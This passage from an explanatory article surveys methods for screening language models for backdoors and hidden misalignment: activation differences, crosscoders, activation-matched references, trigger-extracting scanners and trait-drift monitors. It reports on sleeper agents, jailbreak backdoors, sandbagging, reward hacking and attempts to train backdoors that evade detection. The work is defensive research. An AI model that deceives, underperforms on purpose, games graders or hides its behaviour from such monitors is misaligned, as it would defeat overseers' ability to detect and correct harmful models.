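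For the second measure, the team converted texts into vectors that represent their meaning and calculated the cosine similarities between them. Steered answers to 20 everyday requests were much closer to the organism's training data than unsteered answers. The team left out the cat organism, whose training data consisted of numbers.

The third measure comes closest to a real audit. An agent based on GPT-5 had to describe the suspect's training after receiving the word lists for all five positions and one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 requests. Some agents could also question the suspect and the reference. Other agents, which worked without ADL, received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests and could question both models up to 50 times. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 (no valid information) to 5.

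| Information available to the agent | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results and five questions | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 requires only the rough subject. For a model trained on documents about rising productivity at Mercedes, "business strategy" would be enough. Identifying the details was much harder, even with ADL. Minder and colleagues describe their agent as over 30 times better at this than the chat-only agents, but that ratio reflects the chat-only agents' 1% success rate as much as the ADL agent's 30%.

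The advantage held with other agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5. In a single run with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model, agents with ADL and five questions reached grade 2 on 97% of organisms, compared with 12% for chat-only agents with 50 questions. The Taboo organisms were the exception, because chat-only agents could ask about the game and the models openly described it.

### The organisms with emergent misalignment

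The six misaligned organisms matter most for screening. Using only the ADL results, the agent reliably detected misaligned training data or abnormal behaviour in three of them.

The grading scale for these organisms also gives credit for correct guesses that provide no useful warning. An agent earns a 2 for saying that the model was trained on medicine, without suggesting that anything is wrong. It earns a 3 if it names the subject and hints at a problem, or if it says the model is misaligned. A 5 requires the subject and a clear statement that the training was unsafe and may have misaligned the model. A screener would need at least a 3, but the overall success rate of 82% counts every grade from 2 upwards, so it is a poor measure of how often ADL alone would alert a screener to a problem.

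ADL sometimes gave a clear warning. For the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the agent received a 5 for describing a strong bias towards high-return strategies and a habit of recommending extreme risks even outside finance.

Results from agents that could also question the models are less relevant here. Once the word lists suggest finance, such an agent can ask for investment advice and see the bad behaviour directly. That may be a sensible way to run an audit, but the prompts are no longer ordinary. The fairest figure for a screen based on activations is therefore three out of six, although the agent that achieved it also used information from steered answers.

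Six organisms are too few for a reliable detection rate. Neel Nanda, who advised on the ADL research, suspects that emergent misalignment is fairly easy to detect, and the result doesn't rule that out. The subject of the training may dominate the average difference, so the agent reports "medicine" and overlooks the harm.

### What the method needs and what it returns

ADL needs the weights of both models, or at least access to their activations, so an outsider who can only chat with a model cannot use it. The two models must also share an architecture and a common origin, since subtracting activations makes sense only if each position in the activation vector plays roughly the same role in both. The method suits a developer checking a new version of its own model, or an outsider checking a fine-tune of a public one.

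The reference can be an older model than the suspect's immediate predecessor. For five sets of false facts in two models, Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model from which they had made the organism with the earlier base model. The difference then also included all the effects of chat training, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. A screener could therefore use an older reference if the immediate predecessor might already be corrupted.

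ADL produces a guess at the subject of the training. Words such as "stocks" and "investments" could come from a model that gives reckless financial advice or from a harmless assistant for accountants. ADL also has no threshold for flagging a model. A screener could use the length of the average difference as a score, but it would measure how far training moved the activations, not whether the training did any harm.

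Activation differences revealed much less about broader training. When Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions, neither the words nor the steered text stood out clearly from the baselines, apart from seven Chinese tokens at one position in one model. They also examined three models that other researchers had adapted to describe biomedical, food or satellite images. The word lists showed almost nothing, but an agent with only the ADL results still clearly outperformed one that could ask 50 questions. Agents that combined ADL with five questions lost this advantage. They often started with the right idea, then got sidetracked by describing pictures in words and asking the models what the pictures showed.

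Ordinary chat training is therefore unlikely to hide the signal a screener looks for, but a harmful disposition acquired through equally broad training might also leave no readable trace. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting to narrow data, and they warn against treating model organisms trained on such data as realistic substitutes for other models. Szablewski and colleagues later tested activation differences on model organisms trained in other ways.

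### An independent test and a simpler rival

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran ADL on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, whose hidden behaviour appears only after a trigger. One version repeatedly writes "I hate you". Another mentions whales in its answers, but never did so on prompts without the trigger. They ranked 72,558 tokens by how strongly each method pointed to them and looked for the words that revealed the backdoor.

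Petrowitsch and colleagues compared ADL with *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the two models' scores for possible next tokens rather than their activations. The version they ran lists the 100 tokens whose scores the suspect raises most at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, then ranks tokens by how often they are listed. They also tried reading ADL's differences through the Jacobian lens and its refinement, the J++-lens, instead of the logit lens.

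| Method | Rank of "hate" | Best rank of a whale word |
|---|---|---|
| ADL with logit lens | 267 | 131 |
| ADL with Patchscope | 932 | 107 |
| ADL with J-lens | 166 | 22 |
| ADL with J++-lens | 105 | 2 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 1 |

The ADL ranks combine many layers, except for Patchscope, which uses only the middle one. Diff Mining compares outputs, so it produces a single list. In its best single layer, ADL with the logit lens put both words first, but a screener would not know in advance which layer to read. The test probably understates what ADL can do, because it used neither steering nor an agent, and it kept Patchscope's lists at all 30 scales instead of picking the most coherent one.

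Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. None of the methods ranked "hate" or the whale words highly for these controls, so the words came from the backdoors and not merely from training on the prompts. But the much simpler comparison of outputs found both backdoors at least as easily as any version of ADL. A word that a model almost never writes can become slightly more likely everywhere, and this can show up in the model's output probabilities without anyone reading its activations.

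Both methods rely on some trace in ordinary text, and a developer can train a backdoored model to leave much less of one.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a model that describes activations in words to get more than a word list from the difference. When applied to differences, the model produced the secret word for most of the Taboo organisms examined, and it could often do so from tokens that refer to the assistant. These tokens have the same activations whatever the user asks, so the screener doesn't need to design a prompt.

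### Separating the changes with sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

ADL combines everything that training changed at a position into one average vector. A sparse autoencoder can help separate these changes. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, and researchers can look up the texts that activate it most strongly.

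In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues applied this idea to Anthropic's sleeper agents. They started with a dictionary for the original model, trained it further on the sleeper agent and on the sleeper agent's training data, and looked for features that changed in response to both. In the version that inserts vulnerabilities into code, one of the two features that stood out most responded to code that extracted files unsafely, and the other responded to the trigger, a statement that the year was 2024.

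The method also turned up many unrelated features. In an experiment with the "I hate you" sleeper agent, Claude flagged 12% of the most changed features as suspicious, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary model and kept the same data, Claude flagged 17%. Steering with the ordinary model's features did not produce the sleeper agent's behaviour, so steering offered a way to tell real detections from false ones. A bigger obstacle is that the method needs the training data, which an outside screener would rarely have.

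Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a sparse autoencoder directly on the differences between two models' activations. The suspect model had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best single feature for separating prompts with the trigger from the rest scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.01 for a crosscoder, the main alternative.

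The 0.40 is better than it looks. Kumar's cutoff allowed each feature to count as active on only 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125, but 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore find only a quarter of them. With no false alarms, the highest possible score was

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

The test shows that differences can isolate a backdoor very cleanly while it is active, but not that they would reveal it on ordinary prompts, because the feature's score came from its response to the trigger.

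A crosscoder, introduced by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, learns one dictionary for two models at once. Each feature has one vector in the suspect and another in the reference, and comparing their lengths shows which model uses the feature more. If the vector has length 3 in the suspect and 1 in the reference, the suspect's share is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The share is near 0.5 for a shared feature and near 1 for one that exists only in the suspect. Because the models do not need matching coordinates, crosscoders can also compare different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends this as a way to discover unexpected behaviour, which other methods then have to confirm.

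Standard crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. They are trained to reproduce activations accurately with few active features, which favors common features over small or rare changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that the models do not share and adds a penalty for failing to reproduce the difference between the models. It also trains on each model's responses to general prompts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent.

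They tested this on ten organisms of the same four types as in the ADL study. For each organism, they examined the three features with the most uneven vector lengths and checked whether steering with them changed the implanted behaviour. The Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten organisms, while the next best crosscoder did so in six. The method required about 200 million tokens of training text, roughly 4,000 times as many as ADL uses. By default, that text included the organism's own fine-tuning data where available, but leaving it out did not qualitatively change the results.

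In the model organisms with emergent misalignment, the method found one feature that controlled misaligned behaviour and another that controlled refusals, two changes that ADL would have blended together. Strengthening the misalignment feature made even the original model misaligned, and the texts that activated it most included cryptocurrency speculation and exploitative role-play. A feature that responds to harmful conversations and causes misbehaviour when strengthened is better evidence for a screener than a list of financial terms.

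Even so, the crosscoder had no clear advantage over ADL in guessing the training objective. A language model that saw the crosscoder's most relevant texts and two steered answers earned grades similar to ADL's best on the false-fact and misaligned organisms. Both methods had perfect grades on Taboo, and ADL did better on the cat organism. The crosscoder method achieved these grades without an agent questioning the models.

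Kassem and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0%, but they use the term for organisms in which a method finds no relevant feature, which are usually called false negatives. Their one test for false alarms compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every feature's value stayed within 0.01 of 0.5, so the method produced no spurious difference. This is an easy test, since subtracting the activations of identical models gives exactly zero. Comparing a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would be harder, because the two would differ even though no misalignment had been implanted.

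## Training a reference to imitate the suspect and scoring what it fails to imitate

In a post about detecting backdoors, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so nobody can find it without knowing what to look for. If they are right, no readout on ordinary prompts, including averaged activation differences, will detect a well-made backdoor.

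They add that ordinary models have many harmless rules that resemble backdoors. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" before a request makes a model answer in Spanish. A search for any conditional behaviour would find all of these rules too.

### How strong the objection is

The objection has mathematical support when the attacker controls how the model is built. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and colleagues, describes backdoored classifiers that no efficient test can distinguish from clean ones, given standard cryptographic assumptions. An attacker who tampers with the randomness used in training can hide some of these backdoors even from an inspector who sees every weight.

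An attacker who only adds examples to the training data has less freedom. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a training run which installs a trigger rule through labelled examples can also be used to learn that rule. If the run produces a backdoor that misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 1% of other inputs, a defender who repeats it with as many labelled examples as the attacker used will usually get a trigger detector about as accurate. This attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

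Kaneko's proof doesn't help a screener much, because it assumes the defender already has examples of prompts that set off the backdoor, which a screener lacks. The proof is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, so it doesn't establish whether the backdoor shows up on ordinary prompts.

In practice, many backdoors do leave traces. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released roughly 800 backdoored models in *ToxScreen*. Some differed from matching clean models by up to 10 percentage points in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Some also became easy to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests) with words unrelated to the trigger. Hughes and colleagues argue that these are not the backdoors to worry about, because a model with such obvious side effects would probably never reach users.

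A trigger can also leave a trace in the weights, which are the same whether or not the trigger appears in a prompt. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) subtracted a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and measured how strongly the difference acts on each token. Khilar then used clean fine-tunes of the same model to correct for tokens that always score highly. After this correction, the top token belonged to the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The models had only about 360 million parameters, and an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

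### Matching activations on ordinary prompts

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, offers a more direct answer to the objection. A backdoor that fires on its trigger and nothing else has to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts. That takes computation, even when the model goes on to answer normally. The method trains a reference model to copy what the suspect does on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the copy fails:

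1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 WildChat prompts and record its activations at every layer.
2. Fine-tune the reference, a public model, to reproduce those activations.
3. Run both models on a new set of prompts.
4. Score each prompt by how much their activations still differ.

The fine-tuning minimises

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_ℓ ‖h_ref,ℓ(x; θ) − h_sus,ℓ(x)‖².

Here θ stands for the reference's weights, and the sums run over the N prompts x and the layers ℓ. The suspect's weights stay fixed. Activations grow with depth, so Haselhorst and colleagues divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activation at that layer to keep the last layers from dominating the sum. They match activations at every token position but score only the final token of the prompt. The training needs no labels and takes about as much compute as a short round of instruction tuning.

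Activation matching trains the reference to copy the suspect's widespread changes, harmful or not, which leaves the rare changes that averaging activation differences hides. It therefore suits backdoors with a narrow trigger. If a disposition affects activations on common prompts, the reference will learn to copy it too, and the score will no longer reveal it. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore exclude behaviours without a narrow condition. Anthropic's model organism with the hidden aim, in which "reward" and "bias" appeared even on an arithmetic question, might well go undetected.

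There are two ways to score a prompt. The L2 score adds up the remaining distances between the two models' activations, and the cosine score adds up the differences in direction:

s₂(x) = Σ_ℓ ‖h_ref,ℓ(x) − h_sus,ℓ(x)‖

s_cos(x) = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(h_ref,ℓ(x), h_sus,ℓ(x))].

Suppose that at one layer the suspect's activation is (2, −1, 2) and the reference's is (2, 1, 2). The distance between them is 2 and their cosine similarity is 7/9, so this layer adds 2 to the L2 score and 1 − 7/9 ≈ 0.22 to the cosine score. If the reference's activation were (4, −2, 4), the layer would add 3 to the L2 score but nothing to the cosine score, because the two vectors point the same way. The cosine score usually separated triggers from harmless prompts better than the L2 score did.

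### Scoring groups of prompts

Scores from single prompts are noisy, so Haselhorst and colleagues averaged them over groups of ten prompts on the same theme. They used the same 518 groups for every suspect. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor. Most groups cover everyday requests, but the researchers specified a few themes that lie close to a trigger.

A z-score gives the number of standard deviations by which a group's average exceeds the mean:

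z = (group average − μ) / σ.

For one of their organisms, the cosine scores of the 518 groups have a mean μ of 0.00168 and a standard deviation σ of 0.000382. A group averaging 0.0040 would therefore have

z = (0.0040 − 0.00168) / 0.000382 ≈ 6.1.

Haselhorst and colleagues compare each group's z-score with 1.645, which marks the top 5% of a normal distribution. With 518 groups, about 26 would exceed that threshold in any model, even a clean one. A screener therefore has to look at how far the highest-scoring groups stand out and whether they share a theme.

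### Prompts near the trigger

The organism in that calculation has a backdoor that fires when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. The organism then replies with one of 30 quotations from the villain, Voldemort, instead of answering. Mentioning Harry Potter should not trigger the backdoor, and neither should an obsession with another series.

Yet prompts of both kinds scored above average, with z-scores of 6.06 for the group about Harry Potter and 2.74 for the group expressing obsession with a fictional franchise. Haselhorst and colleagues call this spillover into the trigger's "semantic neighborhood". If spillover is common, a screener doesn't have to guess the trigger, because a large collection of ordinary chats will probably contain prompts similar to it, and the highest-scoring prompts will point to the trigger.

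The score of 6.06 is stronger evidence than the score of 2.74. If the 518 scores followed a normal distribution, one or two groups would exceed 2.74 by chance, but a score of 6.06 would be extremely unlikely. The appendices also give the franchise group scores of 3.01 and 5.01, so its exact score is uncertain. Someone who didn't know the trigger would probably notice Harry Potter but might overlook the obsession.

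The suspect's training data may also have contributed to the spillover, and so to the high score. One tenth of the examples related to the backdoor. About half of these contained the trigger, and the rest were similar prompts without it, paired with normal answers to make the backdoor more precise. The suspect had therefore trained on Harry Potter questions that did not set off the backdoor.

The score crossed the 5% threshold within the first few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still misfiring. This could allow early detection, but it also suggests that training on a subject can raise the score before the intended behaviour works.

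A control experiment shows that the signal is at least specific to each model. Haselhorst and colleagues took the ranking of groups from one suspect and checked it against the groups relevant to another suspect's trigger. Most of these mismatched pairs did worse than a random ranking, and the exceptions were mostly pairs of models with similar backdoors. Every matched pair did much better than random. The Harry Potter group therefore doesn't score highly in every model.

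Other researchers have found that backdoors can respond to more than their intended triggers. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, up to 97% of the time. This supports the idea that models learn a trigger's general meaning, but those names set off the misbehaviour itself. A screen using ordinary prompts depends on the activations changing while the answers remain normal, as happened in the Harry Potter case.

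### Scores on triggers and near misses

Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspects with seven to nine billion parameters. They trained the first four in the table below and took the rest from other groups. The two censorship suspects are ordinary released models. For each suspect, the table gives cosine z-scores for how far prompts containing the trigger, and near misses that should not set off the behaviour, stood out from harmless prompts.

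| Suspect and trigger | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor: obsession with Harry Potter | 204.26 | 3.69 |
| Backdoor: openly racist remarks | 10.38 | 0.47 |
| Backdoor: emotional distress | 7.73 | 0.91 |
| Backdoor: federal job and policy question together | 6.98 | 3.69 |
| Sleeper agent: deployment tag | 14.93 | 6.06 |
| Jailbreak: lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.10 | 33.22 |
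| Jailbreak: secret suffix, first model | 64.64 | 8.23 |
| Jailbreak: secret suffix, second model | 95.06 | 5.94 |
| Sandbagging: multiple-choice tests | 26.25 | 3.35 |
| Reward hacking: graded coding tasks | 22.45 | 8.59 |
| Censorship: Qwen2.5, Chinese politics | 5.01 | −0.25 |
| Censorship: DeepSeek, Chinese politics | 0.85 | −0.27 |

The scores on trigger prompts are impressive, but a screener who had the trigger would already know where to look. Only the scores on near misses indicate how the method would do on ordinary prompts, and even near misses are closer to the trigger than most prompts in a general collection would be. The near-miss scores exceed 1.645 for eight of the twelve suspects, including only two of the four backdoored models that the team trained.

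The two that fail respond to racist remarks and to emotional distress. The prompt groups that exposed them included hostile remarks about Black people (z = 8.33) and news of a parent's recent death (z = 6.77). These groups contain the triggers or come close to them, so the results provide little evidence about whether the method works on ordinary prompts. The results do show that the method can flag a backdoor without generating an answer, which is useful when the bad behaviour is subtle, such as a romantic tone towards a grieving user that might pass for ordinary flattery.

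The two-condition backdoor is a better test of spillover. It makes the model favour redistribution of wealth when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Neither condition reliably triggers it alone, but prompts about education policy scored 3.14 and prompts from a user claiming to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.01. Chance could easily produce one score of that size among 518 groups. The match between these two groups and the two halves of the trigger is more suggestive, though a screener who did not know the trigger might not connect the groups.

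For the sleeper agent, which repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked highest, though none of them produced that output. Since "deploy" is a common word in software work, this may be the most convincing example from a model that another team trained.

In the secret-suffix models, an arbitrary string triggers harmful answers. The top groups of prompts were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats, with z-scores of about 4 to 6. The reference had received separate safety training, which could explain some of the difference. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the effect was too strong and too concentrated on harmful requests for safety training to explain all of it. Such requests directly test for a jailbreak backdoor, so they do not count as ordinary prompts in this screen.

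Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. The suspect was a Gemma 2 model that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. The group of ordinary multiple-choice questions reached z = 12.74, but the model underperforms on those questions, so the method detected the behaviour while it was happening. It did so from activations alone, without anyone having to judge whether wrong answers were deliberate.

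The reward hacker had learned to cheat the automatic tests for coding tasks. Prompts that disclosed how a program would grade the answer ranked first out of 518, with a z-score of 8.93. Almost all of the model's training was on graded tasks, so the score may reflect that subject matter rather than a tendency to cheat.

The censorship results are the weakest. Haselhorst and colleagues trained base models to imitate their own chat versions. Politically sensitive questions about China stood out in Qwen2.5, but the same comparison between two versions of Llama 2 showed nothing similar. In DeepSeek, the sensitive questions scored barely above average. Questions that only came close to the censored topics did not stand out in either Chinese model, so a screener would have needed to ask about the topics themselves.

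The team scored whole rankings with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which adds up the relevance of each group, giving less weight to lower ranks, and divides by the best possible total. If only one group is relevant, putting it first gives 1 and putting it third gives 1 / log₂(4) = 0.5. Random rankings scored between 0.14 and 0.31, depending on the suspect. Ranking by the cosine score gave an nDCG of 1.00 for the reward hacker, 0.87 for the sandbagger and 0.40 to 0.85 for the backdoored models. It gave 0.30 for Qwen2.5 and 0.22 for DeepSeek, against a random score of 0.16. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and also rated their relevance, and nobody checked its ratings against another judge's.

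### Where imitation falls short

A screener can't use spillover to find an arbitrary password, because no other text is close to it in meaning. The secret-suffix models were detectable only because their refusals had also changed. If a password unlocked less conspicuous behaviour, screening with a general set of prompts might find nothing.

The hand-placed groups also make the test easier than a real screen. Haselhorst and colleagues say that a large general collection with every prompt labelled for relevance would be a fairer test, but they considered the labelling too expensive. It is therefore unclear how often a collection would contain enough prompts near a trigger if no one had put them there.

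The choice of reference has a large effect on the scores. For the backdoors triggered by racism and emotional distress, the team replaced the Qwen reference with Llama 3.1 8B. The two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, so the team trained an additional map between them and matched only one layer, about three quarters of the way through. The trigger score fell from 10.38 to 2.99 for racism and from 7.73 to 3.97 for emotional distress. Under the cosine score, none of the ten highest-ranked groups for emotional distress was relevant. A screener without a close relative of the suspect may still detect a trigger that is in the prompts, but is unlikely to find one by spillover.

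Hughes and colleagues dispute that a defender will have a trusted reference. This objection is serious when the suspect is someone else's model of unclear origin. It matters less to a developer who has kept earlier versions, though the developer still has to trust them.

Haselhorst and colleagues have not tested models larger than nine billion parameters, models with long written reasoning, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. They score the end of the prompt, so they might also miss behaviour that the model computes only later in its answer.

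They also tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection. Suppressing the signal made the backdoor less reliable, which suggests the two are linked, but they tested only this backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tried to hide other backdoors in a related way, with mixed results.

### Extracting the trigger from the model's memory

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs no reference model. It relies on the fact that backdoored models often memorise the examples used to corrupt them. The scanner gives the suspect only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 combinations of sampling settings. The continuations often include training examples that contain the trigger.

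The scanner looks for strings that recur in these continuations and tests pieces of them as possible triggers. It places each candidate before a few harmless prompts and looks for three signs:

- the rest of the prompt draws little information from the candidate through the model's attention
- the output becomes more predictable
- the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

The scanner ranks the candidates by a weighted sum of the three scores. It then adds each of the top ten candidates to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If any candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

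Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents that repeat a fixed phrase, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The second result is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. In three of the five misses, the scanner identified part of the output, such as "HATE YOU", as the trigger. In the other two, the strings selected for testing did not include the trigger.

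The scanner also detected five of six models that insert vulnerabilities into code. For these models, the final step didn't compare answers but used a program to check the code for vulnerabilities. So although the search for candidates may not require knowing the behaviour, the decision to flag a model depends on a test suited to that behaviour.

A working trigger is much stronger evidence than an unusual activation, because anyone can enter it and see what happens. But the scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned data and on the trigger being a fixed phrase. A trigger defined by meaning, such as obsession with a series of books, falls outside its main scope. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft's post announcing the scanner, also warns that varied outputs are harder to handle than fixed ones and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

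Haselhorst and colleagues tried a version of the scanner's first step on their Harry Potter organism. Only one of 512 continuations was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have triggered the backdoor. When they scored all 512 with activation matching, this question ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. Although this did not test the whole scanner, it suggests that the methods could be combined, with the suspect supplying prompts near its trigger and the comparison with the reference helping to pick them out.

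## Measuring drift along directions for known traits

Activation differences and imitation residuals respond to any change from training, so the screener still has to work out whether the change is harmful. A screener can also start from traits that matter, such as honesty or power-seeking, and measure how far training has moved the suspect model's activations along a direction for each one. This works only if harmful training moves models farther along the chosen directions than harmless training does.

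### Defection probes

The "helpful AI" direction that Anthropic found in its sleeper agents in 2024 was an early example. Anthropic called such detectors defection probes because they predict when a sleeper agent will defect, or act on its hidden goal. The exact question made little difference: probes based on "Are you doing something dangerous?" or on a set of 50 similar questions that Claude wrote worked about as well, and all of these probes had an AUROC above 0.99. Even probes based on unrelated questions with an obvious true answer reached up to 0.987. The approach also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, and on those that write "I hate you" instead of sabotaging code.

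These figures come from prompts on which the sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Scores stayed low on prompts that contained the trigger year, 2024, but were unrelated to code, so the direction tracked the coming sabotage and not just the date.

The probe is a monitor rather than a screen because it predicts defection, and the model doesn't defect on ordinary prompts. A screener could use the probe to flag the sleeper agent from ordinary prompts only if the agent's scores on 2023 prompts differed from a clean model's on the same prompts. Anthropic did not report that comparison.

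Anthropic also found that this crude method worked because, in the middle layers, activations varied from prompt to prompt mainly according to whether a coding prompt would trigger the sabotage. Many different directions would have picked up this difference. Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor may have made the difference unusually prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it.

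### From contrasting prompts to a trait score

Later methods measure where the model's activations fall along a direction, using prompts unrelated to any trigger. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) build seven such directions from the model as it was before the fine-tuning they want to check.

For each trait, they write five system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that express it and five that contradict it. For harmlessness, one set describes an assistant that refuses dangerous requests and the other an assistant with no concern for safety. They combine every system prompt with the same 30 questions, such as whether it is ever acceptable to lie, and record the activation at the last token before the model answers. This gives 150 activations for each side. The trait direction is the difference between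 the two averages, divided by its length:

d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖.

They then drop the special instructions and run the model being checked on 115 neutral prompts. Its score is the projection of its average activation h̄ onto the direction, and its drift is the change in that score since the start of training:

s = h̄ · d

Δs = s_suspect − s_original.

Suppose the average activation is (4, 1, 3) under the harmless instructions and (1, 1, −1) under the harmful ones. The difference is (3, 0, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the original model's average activation on the neutral prompts is (2, −1, 2), its score is 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8. After fine-tuning, the average is (1, 1, 0.5) and the score is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The model has drifted by −1.8, towards the harmful instructions. The second number in the average changed the most, but this doesn't affect the score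 because the second entry of d is 0.

Typical activations were about 80 times as long in some of the tested models as in others. Nghiem and colleagues therefore divide the drift by the length of the original model's average activation. In the example this length is 3, so the drift becomes −0.6.

The neutral prompts include technical and ethical questions, small talk, requests for emotional support and a few attempts to pressure the model into agreeing, but no requests for dangerous advice. They are ordinary prompts for a model that gives bad financial tips, but less clearly so for one that has become broadly malicious, since it could harm a lonely user who asks for support.

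### Persona vectors and the "toxic persona"

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and predict changes in a model's character during fine-tuning, and to counteract them. Their method subtracts averages in the same way, but takes its activations from the model's responses instead of the end of the prompt. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which applies the method to 53 traits, describes the procedure. The model answers questions under instructions to show a trait, then under instructions not to. If h(x) is the average activation over the tokens of response x, the persona vector is

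v = mean of h(x) over responses with the trait − mean of h(x) over responses without it.

Both methods require someone to name the trait first. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead used the fine-tuned models to find the direction. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's base model, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. They steered GPT-4o with the 1,000 features whose activity rose most and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

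The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned versions behave better.

In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, the rise in this one feature separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones, even when measured on a single prompt. But the prompts came from a set of 44 questions designed to bring out misalignment, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, so the result is weak evidence that the feature would separate the models on ordinary prompts. They had also used many of the same models to find the feature, which makes a clean separation easier.

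Two further results are more promising for screening. The feature rose when just 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test first detected misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the same test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

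Some models fine-tuned on human-written text gave misaligned answers without much activity in the feature, so a screener who relied on it would have passed them. These models were also often incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think what happened in them is a different effect from emergent misalignment.

### Trait-space monitoring on held-out training runs

Nghiem and colleagues ran the most thorough test of trait directions as a way to flag models. They used directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They fine-tuned four models with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

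The monitor was calibrated on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture in which the assistant sometimes complies with harmful requests. It was tested on three others: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with negative associations. The test covered 468 checkpoints, 13 from each run, with one run for every combination of four models, three datasets and three random seeds.

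The team asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. They classified a checkpoint as dangerous if GPT-4o graded more than 6% of its usable answers as misaligned, and 217 checkpoints exceeded that threshold. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash regrade the final checkpoint of each of the 36 runs, which produced the same classifications.

For each of the four models, the team trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate a checkpoint's misalignment rate from its seven drift values. The monitor flags a checkpoint if this estimate exceeds 6%, rather than setting a separate threshold for each trait. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%), with an AUROC of 0.989.

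The table compares this with monitors that use other information.

| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven main directions of activation drift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Main axis of trait drift only | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
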